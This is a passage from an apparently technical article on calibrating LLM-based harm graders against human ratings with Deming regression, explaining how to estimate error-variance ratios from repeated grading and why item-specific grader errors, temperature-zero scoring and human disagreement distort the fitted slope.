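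A range of slopes can still answer some questions. The InBody's slope against Carter is well above 1 at all five ratios, so the finding that its scale is more stretched does not depend on λ, although it assumes independent errors and comes from a small sample of 40 people. In the running example, every possible slope is below 1, so an evaluator could conclude without knowing λ that the grader compresses the scale. The evaluator would still need a narrower range to convert a 1.6-point fall in the grader's average into a fall in true harm, which could be anywhere from 1.67 to 3 points.

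### Confidence intervals

For normally distributed errors with constant variances, Manuilova gives a simple formula for the standard error of the slope:

β√[(1 − ρ²)/((n − 2)ρ²)],

where n is the number of responses and ρ is the correlation between x and y. With 200 responses and the running example's values, the standard error is 0.051 and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 0.90. But if the evaluator enters λ = 1, the formula gives an interval from 0.56 to 0.72, which excludes the true slope. The interval covers only sampling error and treats λ as exactly right, so collecting more responses would narrow it around the wrong value.

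The jackknife estimates the slope's standard error from repeated fits instead of a formula. The evaluator fits the line to all n responses to get a slope b, then refits it n times, leaving out a different response each time. Each refit's slope, b₋ᵢ, is used to calculate a pseudo-value, nb − (n − 1)b₋ᵢ. The standard error is the standard deviation of the pseudo-values divided by √n. NCSS multiplies it by a value from the t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom to get the half-width of the confidence interval. Some other programs use n − 1, which makes little difference in a large sample.

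The bootstrap draws many new datasets of n responses from the original one, allowing repeats, and fits a line to each. The simplest version takes the middle 95% of the fitted slopes as the interval. A more elaborate version called BCa adjusts the endpoints for bias and skew.

Manuilova compared these intervals on simulated sets of 100 items, each measured two or three times by both methods. All the intervals did well when the errors were normal with constant variance. When the errors had heavy tails and grew with the value being measured, and each method measured each item twice, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true slope only about 85% of the time, compared with 94% for the jackknife, 92% for the simple bootstrap and 90% for BCa. BCa's lower coverage was surprising because it is supposed to improve on the simple bootstrap.

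Neither resampling method accounts for uncertainty about λ if the evaluator keeps λ fixed. When λ comes from repeated scores, the evaluator should keep each response's scores together and recalculate λ in every new dataset. If several responses come from the same prompt and tend to share errors, it makes sense to leave out or resample whole prompts.

A few extreme points can also distort the fit. *Incorrect least-squares regression coefficients in method-comparison analysis* lists outliers as a cause of wrong slopes in ordinary regression, and Deming regression has the same weakness because it also squares distances. Hawkins and Kraker shifted two of the 100 points in a laboratory dataset, one at each end, and the slope fell from 1.030 to 1.003. Their outlier test sets aside several suspicious points, refits the line and then readmits those that fit it well. It identified both shifted points,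 and removing them brought the slope back to 1.032. In a grading study, an outlier might be a response that the grader completely misread. Deleting it would be a mistake if the grader will make similar errors in production, because those errors are part of its performance.

### When error changes along the scale

Ordinary Deming regression gives every response the same weight. If scores are more precise in some parts of the scale than others, giving the more precise scores more weight makes the slope estimate less variable.

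In laboratory tests, the standard deviation of the error often grows in proportion to the quantity measured. Linnet's weighted Deming regression assumes this pattern. It weights each point by the inverse square of the average of its two estimated true values, one on each method's scale. Because those values depend on the line and the line depends on the weights, the procedure alternates between updating the weights and refitting the line until the results settle. In Manuilova's simulations of such error with two measurements per method, weighting reduced the typical width of the jackknife interval for the slope from about 0.15 to 0.11.

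This version is a poor choice for harm scores. It would give a response scored 1 by both raters 64 times the weight of a response scored 8 by both, but nothing suggests that raters score the milder response eight times as precisely. Manuilova also warns that the procedure converges correctly only if all measurements are positive, and many harmless responses will score 0.

Hawkins and Kraker also found that Linnet's version implicitly assumes that the two scales nearly coincide, because it uses the same weight for a point's x error and y error. In 10,000 simulated datasets with a true intercept of 2 and a slope of 1.5, Linnet's version had a typical slope error of 0.236, compared with 0.093 for a method that weighted the two errors separately. When the true intercept was 0 and the slope was 1, Linnet's version did slightly better, with an error of 0.050 against 0.054. Evaluators can't assume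 that the scales match this closely, since they calibrate a grader because they suspect that its scale differs from the human one.

Hawkins and Kraker's method uses a precision profile, a function that gives the error variance of a measurement at each true value T. One common profile is σ² + (κT)², which is nearly constant for small values and grows in proportion to T² for large ones. The method estimates the line, the true values and, if necessary, σ and κ together by maximum likelihood. If each item is measured only once by each method, the relative precision of the two methods still can't be estimated, so the analyst has to supply a ratio, which is 1 by default.

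The profile doesn't need to be very accurate. In 1,000 simulated datasets, the estimates of σ and κ were badly biased, yet the slope varied no more than it did with the true profile, because only the relative weights matter. In simulations based on three vitamin D tests, using a slightly wrong type of profile also barely worsened the estimates. Assuming equal precision worsened them more when one test was much more precise than the other. For one such pair, the fit that assumed equal precision was only 77% as efficient as a fit with the true profiles for the intercept, and 91% as efficient for the slope.

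On a harm scale, raters may agree about clearly harmless and clearly dangerous responses but disagree about those in between. A profile that only rises with T would not describe this pattern of error. Hawkins and Kraker's software also accepts any pair of profiles the analyst supplies, so an evaluator with repeated scores could fit one for the human and another for the grader, each peaking mid-scale.

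## Estimating the variance ratio from repeated grading

If evaluators can have the same responses scored again, they can estimate λ from the repeated scores and don't need to try a range of ratios.

To estimate λ, the grader scores each response at least twice and at least two people rate it. The true score is the same each time, so any difference between repeated scores is error. If the grader scores a response m times, the within-response variance is the sum of the squared distances of the scores from their mean, divided by m − 1. To pool the responses, add up all the squared distances and divide by the sum of the (m − 1) terms. With two scores for each of n responses, this simplifies to

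Σd²/(2n),

where d is the difference between the two scores. The 2 is needed because a difference contains two errors and has twice the variance of one. The same calculation on the human ratings gives Var(u), and dividing the grader's variance by the human's gives λ.

| Response | Human ratings | d² | Grader's scores | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3 | 1 | 3, 3 | 0 |
| B | 2, 5 | 9 | 3, 4 | 1 |
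| C | 5, 5 | 0 | 6, 4 | 4 |
| D | 7, 6 | 1 | 6, 6 | 0 |
| E | 9, 6 | 9 | 7, 7 | 0 |
| Sum | | 20 | | 5 |

The human variance is 20/10, or 2, and the grader's is 5/10, or 0.5. The ratio of the grader's variance to the human variance is 0.25, as in the running example. This estimate treats all of the grader's error as replicate noise. An error that recurs every time the grader scores a response cancels out of the differences, so the estimate does not include it.

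If the same two people rate every response, a constant difference in their severity inflates the squared differences. If one rated a point higher than the other on average, the expected estimate of Var(u) would be 2.5 instead of 2. The intercept accounts for that difference, so the evaluator should subtract the mean difference from each d before squaring, and divide by 2(n − 1) instead of 2n. The original formula is correct if each response has its own randomly chosen pair of raters, because severity is then part of the noise.

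Some software calculates the ratio from repeated measurements, but it may use coefficients of variation without allowing for a difference between the two means. MedCalc's worked example gives a variance ratio (x over y) of 0.3779, which is the squared ratio of the two coefficients, apart from rounding. Converting the coefficients to variances using the reported means gives a ratio of 0.253.

### Averaging changes the ratio

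Evaluators who have repeated scores usually fit the line to each response's averages. Averaging m independent grades divides the grader's error variance by m, and averaging r independent raters divides the human's by r, so the ratio for the averages is

(Var(v)/m)/(Var(u)/r) = λr/m.

With ten grades and two raters per response, the running example's ratio falls from 0.25 for single scores to 0.05 for averages. An evaluator who fitted the averages but entered 0.25 would get a slope of 0.756 instead of 0.8. With one grade and four raters, the ratio rises to 1, and entering 0.25 would give a slope of 0.887. The standard procedure described in NCSS's manual has this mismatch, because the program fits the line to averages but calculates λ from the variances of single scores. The mismatch has no effect if the grader and the humans score each response equally often, but the program also accepts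 unequal numbers.

Dividing by m understates the error variance if the grader repeats its errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten verdicts per item from several graders and found that the ten were equivalent to only one to two independent verdicts. If the correlation between repeated verdicts on items with the same correct answer is ρ, N verdicts are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. For the small model gemma-3-1b-it, ρ was 0.885, so ten verdicts were equivalent to 1.12 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to 1.13.

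### How precise is the estimate?

Suppose the grader scores each of n responses m times, r different people rate each response, and all errors are independent and normal with constant variances. The estimated λ divided by the true λ then follows an F distribution with n(m − 1) and n(r − 1) degrees of freedom. The 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by the 97.5th percentile of that distribution to the estimate divided by the 2.5th percentile. The table shows the interval for several designs when the estimate is 0.25.

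| Responses | Grades each | Raters each | 95% interval for λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.03 to 1.79 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 0.14 to 0.44 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 0.16 to 0.37 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 0.17 to 0.37 |
| 200 | 2 | 2 | 0.19 to 0.33 |

The five responses in the worked table are far too few to estimate the variance ratio reliably. Extra LLM grades are easy to collect but soon stop helping, because the human variance is still uncertain. With 50 responses and two human raters each, even unlimited LLM grading would leave an interval of 0.16 to 0.36 for the ratio.

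Grader noise varies more across responses than the F interval assumes. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three graders judged 141 responses to prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark as safe or unsafe. The variance of the replicate noise ranged from 0.001 for specialized advice to 0.033 for sex crimes. If half the responses had no grader noise and the other half had twice the average noise variance, the standard error of λ in the design with 50 responses and two grades would be about 32% larger than the F distribution implies.

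When we bootstrap whole responses, we recompute the within-response variances, λ, the averages and the slope for each resampled dataset. The spread of the slopes therefore reflects the uncertainty in λ and allows for noise that varies between responses.

In the design with 50 responses and two scores on each side, the uncertainty in λ hardly matters. An approximate calculation gives the slope a standard error of 0.070 if λ is known and 0.072 if the evaluator estimates it from the same repeats. The uncertainty matters much more if the evaluator has single scores for 200 responses and repeats only 20 of them. The interval for λ is then 0.10 to 0.62, which corresponds to slopes from 0.88 down to 0.69, and the standard error of the slope rises from 0.051 with λ known to about 0.07 with λ estimated. The bootstrap should draw separately from the 20 repeated responses and the 180 others, so that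 every resampled dataset has 20 repeated responses.

### What changes between repeats

These intervals describe the errors that vary between repeats, which depend on how the evaluator repeats the scoring.

| What changes | What the within-response variance includes |
|---|---|
| Nothing: same prompt, settings and model version | Random sampling of the output and small computing differences |
| The day | Also any changes in the provider's systems |
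| The wording of the prompt | Also errors tied to a particular wording |
| The temperature | A mixture of the noise at each setting |
| The model or its version | Also differences between models in scale and judgment |
| The occasion, with the same human rater | Lapses of attention and changes of mind |
| The human rater | Also differences in severity and interpretation |

The repeats should have the same sources of error as the calibration scores. If one fixed version of a model produced all the scores, v does not include differences between versions. An update may also change α and β, so it calls for a new calibration. Repeating the grading on several days makes sense if the calibration scores also come from several days. Even at temperature zero, differences in computation can affect the results. Messing cites research in which such differences gave models' accuracy a standard deviation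 of up to nine percentage points.

The effect of rewording is harder to classify. If a new wording raises every score by half a point, it has changed the grader's intercept. If it raises some scores and lowers others, the resulting departures from the line belong in v, even if the evaluator always uses the same wording. To separate the two effects, the evaluator can grade every response with every wording, subtract each wording's average from its scores, and calculate the within-response variance from what remains.

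The size of the rewording matters too. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested seven graders at temperature zero with typos, extra line breaks, and synonyms for some verbs and adjectives in the prompt. It treats a fully rewritten prompt as a new instrument that needs its own test. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) proposes paraphrasing the whole scoring instruction, because anyone who deploys a grader has to choose one wording. The proposed design, with 210 responses and three wordings, recovered the effect of wording on average in 200 simulations, but single studies were unreliable. For a simulated grader that always gave the same score under the same wording, the estimated variance between wordings averaged 0.177, with a standard deviation of 0.183.

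### Experiments with repeated grading

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini grade two responses to each of 29 tasks, including coding, writing and ethics. Each grader scored every response 50 times on a scale of 1 to 10, with the same prompt and a temperature of 1. The reliability of a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Over both graders, the variance within questions was 0.359 (44.7% of the total), which is a standard deviation of about 0.60 points.

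Those reliabilities are low partly because the responses were similar. Yagubyan chose good answers, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4. The same noise would give a reliability of 0.88 if the responses varied as much as those in the running example. With a human error variance of 2, λ would be 0.18. The noise could also be larger in the middle of the scale, because a response that usually gets a 9 or 10 has little room to score higher. Yagubyan attributes the remaining 55.3% of the variance to real differences in quality, but that share also includes any errors that the graders repeated in all 50 trials.

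The grader in *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had less random variation. GPT-4o Mini graded 200 outputs per task ten times at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. The scores for a single output still varied, with an average standard deviation of 0.043 to 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the quality being graded. When three different models graded the same outputs, the standard deviation between them was 0.100 to 0.221.

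Dalerci and colleagues describe the variation between models as two to four times the variation within one model, but they are comparing standard deviations. λ uses variances, and the variance between models is about 5 times the variance within one model for faithfulness to the source text and 17 times for sensitivity to irrelevant material. Using different models as repeats would therefore give a much larger λ. That value would be wrong for a study that calibrates only GPT-4o Mini, because it includes the other models' severity. Mistral-Large-3, for example, gave faithfulness scores 0.075 points higher on average.

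The largest of these experiments reports agreement instead of variance. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, sampled 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Twelve graders each scored every response ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The share of scores that matched the grader's most common score for that response was 70% to 80% for the most consistent graders and 40% to 50% for the least consistent.

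You can't get the numerator of λ from an agreement rate because the rate doesn't measure how large the disagreements are. Suppose 75% of a response's scores match the most common score. If the remaining scores are all one point higher, the variance is 0.19, but if they are all two points higher, it is 0.75. The scores also bunched near the top of the scale, and some graders gave rejected responses an average of 7 to 8 out of 10. A grader that gave almost every response an 8 would have very little replicate noise but would be of little use.

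### Temperature zero hides errors

Suppose a grader assigns a response a 55% probability of a 6 and a 45% probability of a 7, which average 6.45. If the grader samples from those probabilities, its scores have a variance of 0.25. At temperature zero it always picks the more likely score, 6, so the replicate noise disappears, but it now makes the same error every time, scoring 0.45 points below its own average. The mean squared distance from 6.45 falls only from 0.25 to 0.20. Messing makes the same point about temperature zero and adds that a grader that reasons before scoring can get locked into early wording that doesn't represent the other answers it might have given.

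Suppose the grader in the running example is switched to temperature zero. Its error variance stays at 0.5, but it now makes the same error every time it grades a given response. The correct λ is still 0.25 and the slope is still 0.8. Repeated grading with the same prompt would give a within-response variance of zero, so the evaluator would enter λ = 0 and get a slope of 0.956, which would make the grader seem to match the human scale almost perfectly. In programs that put the human variance in the numerator, such as NCSS and MedCalc, the calculated ratio would be infinite.

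Setting the temperature to zero removes only some of the noise. In a separate test, Yagubyan had the graders choose the better of two responses. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4o-mini's choices differed from its most common choice for the same pair 13.3% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1-mini's did 13.9% of the time. At temperature zero, the rates were 2.8% and 7.9%. Rewording the prompt at the default temperature changed the most common choice in 5 of 20 cases.

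If a grader's output probabilities are available, the evaluator can multiply each possible score by its probability and add the results. In the example, that would give 6.45, without sampling noise or rounding. Girrbach and colleagues found that such scores and ordinary 10-point scores had the highest correlations with reference ratings from people or GPT-4, averaging close to 0.6 for strong graders. Much of the disagreement remained even without sampling noise, though some must come from errors in the reference ratings.

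### Why a single run cannot supply λ

Some reliability coefficients, such as KR-20 for checklist grading, require grading each response only once. KR-20 estimates the reliability of the total score from how consistently the checklist items separate strong responses from weak ones. An evaluator might hope to estimate the grader's error variance by multiplying the variance of the total scores by one minus this reliability.

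Zhu shows why this calculation fails. Zhu constructed 210 short science answers, each with a checklist of ten claims, so that the correct verdict on every claim was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts for 180 of the answers and got 4.72% of the claims wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, which contain no grader error. The correct totals had a standard deviation of 2.16, so the calculation would give a perfect grader an error variance of about 2.2. If the human error variance were 2, λ would be estimated as 1.1 when it should be zero.

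The coefficient is well below 1 even for a perfect grader because it counts inconsistency among the checklist items as error, even though an answer can contain one claim and omit another without any grading mistake. If the grader is too generous to an answer on several claims, those errors make the items look more consistent and can raise the coefficient. In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 at the same 4.72% error rate, depending on how much the answers differed in quality.

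The near-identical values for Haiku and the correct verdicts were partly a coincidence. The 95% interval for their difference was about ±0.07, and independent errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to 0.47. But the simulations support the same conclusion without relying on that match. Zhu found similar problems with two other single-run measures of pass/fail decisions. For correct verdicts, a dependability index was 0.54 to 0.68 and estimated classification accuracy was 0.75 to 0.85, though a perfect grader's accuracy is 1.

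Zhu also criticizes how Choi and colleagues interpret reliability. Choi and colleagues estimate a hidden quality for each response and calculate the share of the variance in those estimates that is not due to uncertainty. They take a share below 0.7 as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to act as a grader. Zhu objects that the share also depends on how much the responses differ. In the running example, if the variance of the true scores fell from 4 to 1, the grader's reliability would fall from 0.84 to 0.56, even though its errors had not changed.

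Reliabilities from repeated scoring can supply λ if the evaluator also knows the variances of the scores:

λ = (1 − reliability of y) × Var(y) / [(1 − reliability of x) × Var(x)].

In the running example this is 0.5/2, or 0.25. Each reliability must come from the same set of responses as the variance it multiplies.

### Is human disagreement error?

The denominator of λ depends on what counts as a human error. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that many rating tasks have more than one correct answer. Vague instructions or different cultural backgrounds may lead two careful people to disagree about whether a comment is toxic. Their model separates such differences in interpretation from lapses of attention and from the variation that arises when a rater finds several options reasonable but has to pick one.

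Suppose the human error variance of 2 in the running example consists of 0.5 from lapses and 1.5 from stable differences in interpretation. If different people rate each response, the denominator of λ is 2 and λ is 0.25. If the same person rates each response twice, only the lapses vary, so the denominator is 0.5 and λ is 1. Using λ = 1 in the regression would give a slope of 0.641.

If the aim is to match the average judgment of a population of raters, the denominator is still 2, because both lapses and differences in interpretation move a randomly chosen rater's scores away from that average. This holds even if the minority view is reasonable, although someone who considers the differences legitimate might prefer the smaller denominator.

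If the aim is to match one particular person's considered judgment, the denominator shrinks, but the numerator also changes. That person's stable interpretations become part of the true score, which then has a variance of 5.5. The grader's scores don't track those interpretations, so the grader's error variance around the new line is 1.2 instead of 0.5. The correct λ is therefore 1.2/0.5 = 2.4, and the slope is 0.58. The ratio of 1 from same-person repeats is wrong for both aims because it leaves differences in interpretation out of both variances.

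When raters must choose one option, the effect can look like either noise or bias. If a rater considers 4, 5 and 6 equally reasonable and picks one at random, the choice adds a variance of 0.67, which repeated ratings would reveal. Always picking the lowest reasonable score instead adds a bias that repeated ratings wouldn't reveal. Guerdan and colleagues prove that when raters can't indicate that several answers are reasonable, their single choices don't determine which sets of answers they consider reasonable, even if nobody makes a mistake. They recommend options that cover every case, or asking raters to select all the answers they find reasonable.

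In the simulations for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved grader selection more than any other change tested. Raters' lapses of attention affected selection less than forcing them to pick one answer did, because human lapses affect the comparison with every grader. In Deming regression, lapses matter even with only one grader, because they add to Var(u). The final version of the paper covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. Standard validation with forced choices sometimes selected graders that performed up to 31% worse than those selected using all the answers raters considered reasonable.

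Deming regression assumes a single true score per response, so it can't fully represent this view. It can use an average judgment as the true score, as long as the evaluator specifies whose judgments are averaged. To measure how much of the disagreement is stable, several people can rate the same responses twice, a few weeks apart. The variance between each person's two ratings of the same response estimates the lapses, and the additional variance between people estimates the differences in severity and interpretation. If raters remember their earlier ratings, the estimate for lapses will be too low.

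## Errors that repeated grading cannot reveal

Suppose the grader in the running example also makes item-specific errors. For instance, it might score a response too low every time it grades it because the response begins with a legal disclaimer. Suppose these errors have a variance of 1.0 and are unrelated to true harm and to the human's errors. The grader's total error variance is then 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5, and the variance of its scores rises from 3.06 to 4.06. The slope is still 0.8, and the covariance with the human ratings is still 3.2.

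Grading every response twice would not expose the new errors, because they cancel out of the difference between the two grades. The estimate of the grader's error variance would still be 0.5, so λ would still appear to be 0.25. The correct value is 1.5/2, or 0.75.

The table shows the Deming regression slopes for several ways of obtaining λ. The last column is the estimated fall in true harm if a safety fix lowers the grader's average by 1.6 points.

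| Source of λ | λ | Fitted slope | Inferred fall in true harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the grader's error (correct) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Repeats with several wordings | 0.45 | 0.92 | 1.75 |
| Repeats with one wording | 0.25 | 1.04 | 1.54 |
| Repeats with one wording, ten grades averaged | 0.025 | 1.10 | 1.45 |
| Repeats at temperature zero | 0 | 1.27 | 1.26 |

With λ = 0.25, a grader that compresses the human scale seems to stretch it slightly. Deming regression uses only the ratio of the error variances, so it accounts for the extra scatter by raising both in proportion. The fitted line implies an error variance of 2.92 for the human and 0.73 for the grader, but the repeated scores gave 2 and 0.5. An evaluator who compares these values in a large enough sample will see that something is missing from the model.

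Averaging ten grades makes the slope worse. It cuts the replicate noise to 0.05 but leaves the item-specific variance at 1.0, so the correct ratio for the averages is 1.05/2, or 0.525. The ratio estimated from the repeats is 0.025, 21 times too small. An evaluator who ignored the repeats and used single grades with the default λ of 1 would get a slope of 0.74, much closer to the true slope.

Identical scores on repeated runs do not show that a grader is accurate either. In a pilot with 20 responses, Zhu found that a grader gave the same scores on two runs, which produced a reliability coefficient of 1.000. A consistently bad grader would have had the same coefficient. This is one reason Zhu prefers to vary the wording of the instructions, but doing so exposes only the errors that depend on the wording. The second row of the table assumes that these errors make up 0.4 of the item-specific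 variance of 1.0, and the slope is still too steep.

### Overcorrection in other fields

Carroll and Ruppert (1996) warn against this mistake in *The Use and Misuse of Orthogonal Regression in Linear Errors-in-Variables Models*. They argue that analysts often misuse orthogonal regression because they ignore equation error, the effect of item-specific error. Typically, the analyst estimates the ratio of the two measurement-error variances, enters it, and gets a slope that is too steep. The method is supposed to undo the flattening caused by noise in x, but it overcorrects because it attributes scatter from equation error to that noise. They conclude that estimating the ratio is not enough without a careful assessment of equation error.

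They also describe rarer cases, including one from geology, in which the correction can be too strong or too weak depending on the sizes of the variances. This can happen with graders too. Suppose the same person rates each response twice, and these repeats give a human error variance of 0.5 when the true value is 2. The grader's repeats also give 0.5, so λ seems to be 1 when it should be 0.75, and the slope is 0.74 instead of 0.8. The repeats have missed error variance on both sides, but more on the human side.

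Warton et al. (2006) draw the same distinction in a review of line-fitting for allometry, the study of how organisms' parts and functions scale with size. They stress that measurement error and equation error affect the choice of method in quite different ways.

Laboratory medicine has a similar problem, called a matrix effect. Other substances in a blood or urine sample can raise or lower a test's reading, and they do so each time the laboratory tests that sample. Manuilova simulated 100 samples whose true values had a standard deviation of 25. Two tests measured each sample at least twice, with replicate noise of 2.5, and the true slope was 1. Manuilova then gave the test on the y axis a matrix effect with a standard deviation between half and ten times that of the noise, and simulated 2,000 datasets for each setting.

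Deming regression did well when the matrix effect was no larger than the noise. When it was much larger, the fitted slope was too steep and the intercept too low. The formula gives a slope of about 1.01 for a matrix effect equal to the noise, 1.13 for one five times as large, and 1.62 for one ten times as large. Increasing the number of repeats from two to ten did not remove the bias. The bias was small when the matrix effect was small because the true values varied much more than the noise. In the running example, human error is large and the responses differ less, so an item-specific standard deviation only 1.4 times that of the replicate noise raises the slope from 0.8 to 1.04.

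Manuilova also tested a method that does not use λ. It subtracts the error variance of the x measurements, estimated from their repeats, and makes no assumption about the size of the y errors. Its slopes were unbiased even with the strongest matrix effect. When there was no matrix effect, they varied only slightly more than the Deming slopes.

That method failed when both tests had equally strong matrix effects. Repeating x did not reveal its matrix effect, and in the strongest setting the formula gives a slope of about 0.5 instead of 1. Deming regression was unbiased in this case because adding equal variances to both sides left the ratio at its correct value of 1. An evaluator can't assume these added variances are equal for a language model and a person. Manuilova notes that a statistical model with matrix effects in both tests has too many unknowns, so the analyst has to assume either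 that the two effects are equal or that x has none.

### How large are item-specific errors?

In Sunkavalli's audit, twelve graders running at a temperature of 0.7 each scored 977 Brazilian essays three times. The essays were practice answers for the national school-leaving exam, which examiners score from 0 to 1,000. Repeating the scoring let Sunkavalli separate a grader's stable disagreement about an essay from the random variation between its runs. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmark design, used three runs for the same reason.

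| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essays on the same prompt | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Essay prompts | 836 | 3.5% |
| Severity of graders | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Grader by essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Grader by prompt | 245 | 1.0% |
| Replicate noise | 1,877 | 7.8% |

The grader-by-essay variance measures how much a grader's scores for a particular essay consistently depart from what its general severity and the other graders' scores would predict. It is 1.85 times the replicate variance. If an evaluator calibrated a typical grader from this panel and estimated its error from repeats alone, the numerator of λ would be 1,877 instead of 5,348, too small by a factor of 2.8. The factor of 3 in the running example is therefore not extreme. Averaging three repeats would lower the error variance only to about 4,100.

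These figures are approximate because the grader-by-essay variance includes differences in slope and leaves out fully shared errors. The human reference has only one score per essay, so the audit can't supply the denominator of λ.

Severity has the largest variance of the three main grader effects, but it doesn't bias the slope when an evaluator calibrates a single grader, because the intercept absorbs it. Of the twelve models, the most lenient averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe 189 points below, yet all had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays that two trained people had each scored. The two people's averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the averages of the eleven models that graded these essays were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

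Sunkavalli regraded some essays at temperature zero and estimated that random sampling at the original temperature had caused between 38% and 100% of the replicate variance, depending on the grader. One grader became fully deterministic. But severity hardly changed, as no grader's average moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

Consistency didn't make the graders accurate. At a temperature of 0.7, nine of the twelve needed only one score to reach a reliability of 0.80 across repeats, and the other three needed two. On the English essays, Sunkavalli tested whether the best grader matched one trained person's scores as closely as the second person did. It did so on one of the four sets. On another, its typical error was 3.54 points, compared with 1.88 between the two people.

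Scoring more aspects of an essay doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the errors on different aspects may be correlated, and correlated errors don't average out when the scores are added. The Brazilian exam has five criteria, and a grader that scores all of them in one call may let a general impression affect each score. When six cheaper models scored each criterion in a separate call, the median correlation between errors on different criteria fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

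Repeated grading also can't reveal how scores will change when the provider changes the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average score shifted in every pair, by 19 to 133 points. Rescoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts with at least 86% probability. Detecting the smallest shift would take about 100 essays.

### A check that uses two humans

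Sunkavalli also asked whether the graders compress the human scale. On the Brazilian essays, they seemed to. Their scores averaged 62 points above the human score for the fifth of essays that the human reference rated lowest, and 216 points below it for the fifth rated highest.

Noise in the human scores would produce this pattern even with a perfect grader. In the running example, a grader exactly on the human scale would appear to score 1.33 points too low on the responses the human rated 9.

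To avoid this, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by the first person's score and then compared the graders with the second person. If the two people's errors are independent, the second person is no more likely to have overrated an essay that the first overrated than any other essay. As a control, Sunkavalli checked whether the second person's scores seemed compressed relative to the first person's.

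The results varied by essay set. In two sets, all eleven graders compressed the scale, and the control showed no compression. The median slope of the gap between grader and human scores was −0.72 on a scale with a 5-point range and −3.28 on one with a 12-point range. The third set showed no compression, and the pattern reversed in the fourth, which consisted of long narratives. Sunkavalli concludes that the compression is real on some tasks and that the figures for the Brazilian essays are upper bounds.

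### What recalibration can repair

Sunkavalli then tried to correct the graders' scores on the Brazilian essays, using human-scored essays as anchors and testing the corrections on 400 others. Without correction, the typical error was 191 points. Subtracting each grader's average bias reduced it to 167 points with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A straight-line correction based on 100 anchors reduced the error to 154 points, and matching the whole distribution of scores reduced it only to 178, probably because it fitted the anchors too closely.

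Most of the benefit came from the first 10 anchors because they are enough to remove much of the bias. Anchors can't remove a grader's disagreement about particular essays. Some of the remaining 154 points must also be human error, since the reference scores are noisy.

The running example shows the same limit without human noise. Suppose the evaluator knows α and β exactly and converts each grade to the human scale. The typical error of a converted score is √1.5/0.8, or 1.53 points. With unlimited repeated grades per response, it would be √1.0/0.8, or 1.25 points. Averaging over many responses would make the mean accurate, but these errors would still affect decisions about single responses. In Sunkavalli's audit, a severe grader wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a cutoff of 600 points. Subtracting its average bias cut that to 10%, but it then wrongly passed 16%.

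### Stable verdicts, irrelevant wording

Safety graders can also be consistent for the wrong reasons. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, had eleven models choose the safer of two responses to prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse. Three people had judged each of the 2,303 pairs.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant first reran the graders at temperature zero. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 0% for Mistral 8x7b to 5.7% for GPT-4 Turbo. They attribute the changes partly to servers processing requests in batches, which introduces tiny numerical differences that can change a verdict when the grader judges the two responses about equally safe. The changes mostly canceled out, and no model's overall win rate moved by more than 0.6 percentage points.

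Then they paired each response with an altered copy of itself. In one test, the copy began with an apology and a refusal but went on to give the same content, harmful or not, so the right verdict was a tie. But GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copies by a net 97 percentage points (the share it judged safer minus the share it judged less safe). The figure was 83 for GPT-4o and 40 for Mistral 8x7b, the model that had never changed a verdict. Command R preferred the originals by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost neutral.

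Longer wording had less effect. When another model lengthened a response without changing its meaning, most graders showed little preference or favored the shorter original by at most 25 points.

The effects were smaller in a more realistic test, in which the graders compared responses from two models and the researchers altered all of one model's responses. Adding an apology changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and by more than 2 points for nine of the eleven graders. Making the responses longer changed it by 2 points or less.

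Because these graders compared pairs, the percentages can't be converted into an error variance for scores. But even a modest preference can distort the calibration. Suppose 30% of the responses in the running example open with an apology, regardless of how harmful they are, and each apology lowers the grader's score by 2 points. The item-specific variance is then 0.3 × 0.7 × 2², or 0.84. With the λ of 0.25 from repeated grading, Deming regression would return a slope of exactly 1, so the compression would go undetected.

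Agreement with people doesn't rule out such a preference. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that graders that agreed more with the human judges were not necessarily less sensitive to irrelevant wording. If most of the safe responses in a validation set contain an apology, a grader that favors apologies will often agree with people. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried a majority vote of three models with partly opposing biases. It was more robust than most single graders, but apologies and the order of the responses still affected it.

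### Two slopes that do not need λ

An evaluator who has a second human rating of each response can estimate β without knowing anything about the grader's error variance. One way is to subtract the human error variance from the variance of x:

β = s_xy/(s_xx − Var(u)) = 3.2/(6 − 2) = 0.8.

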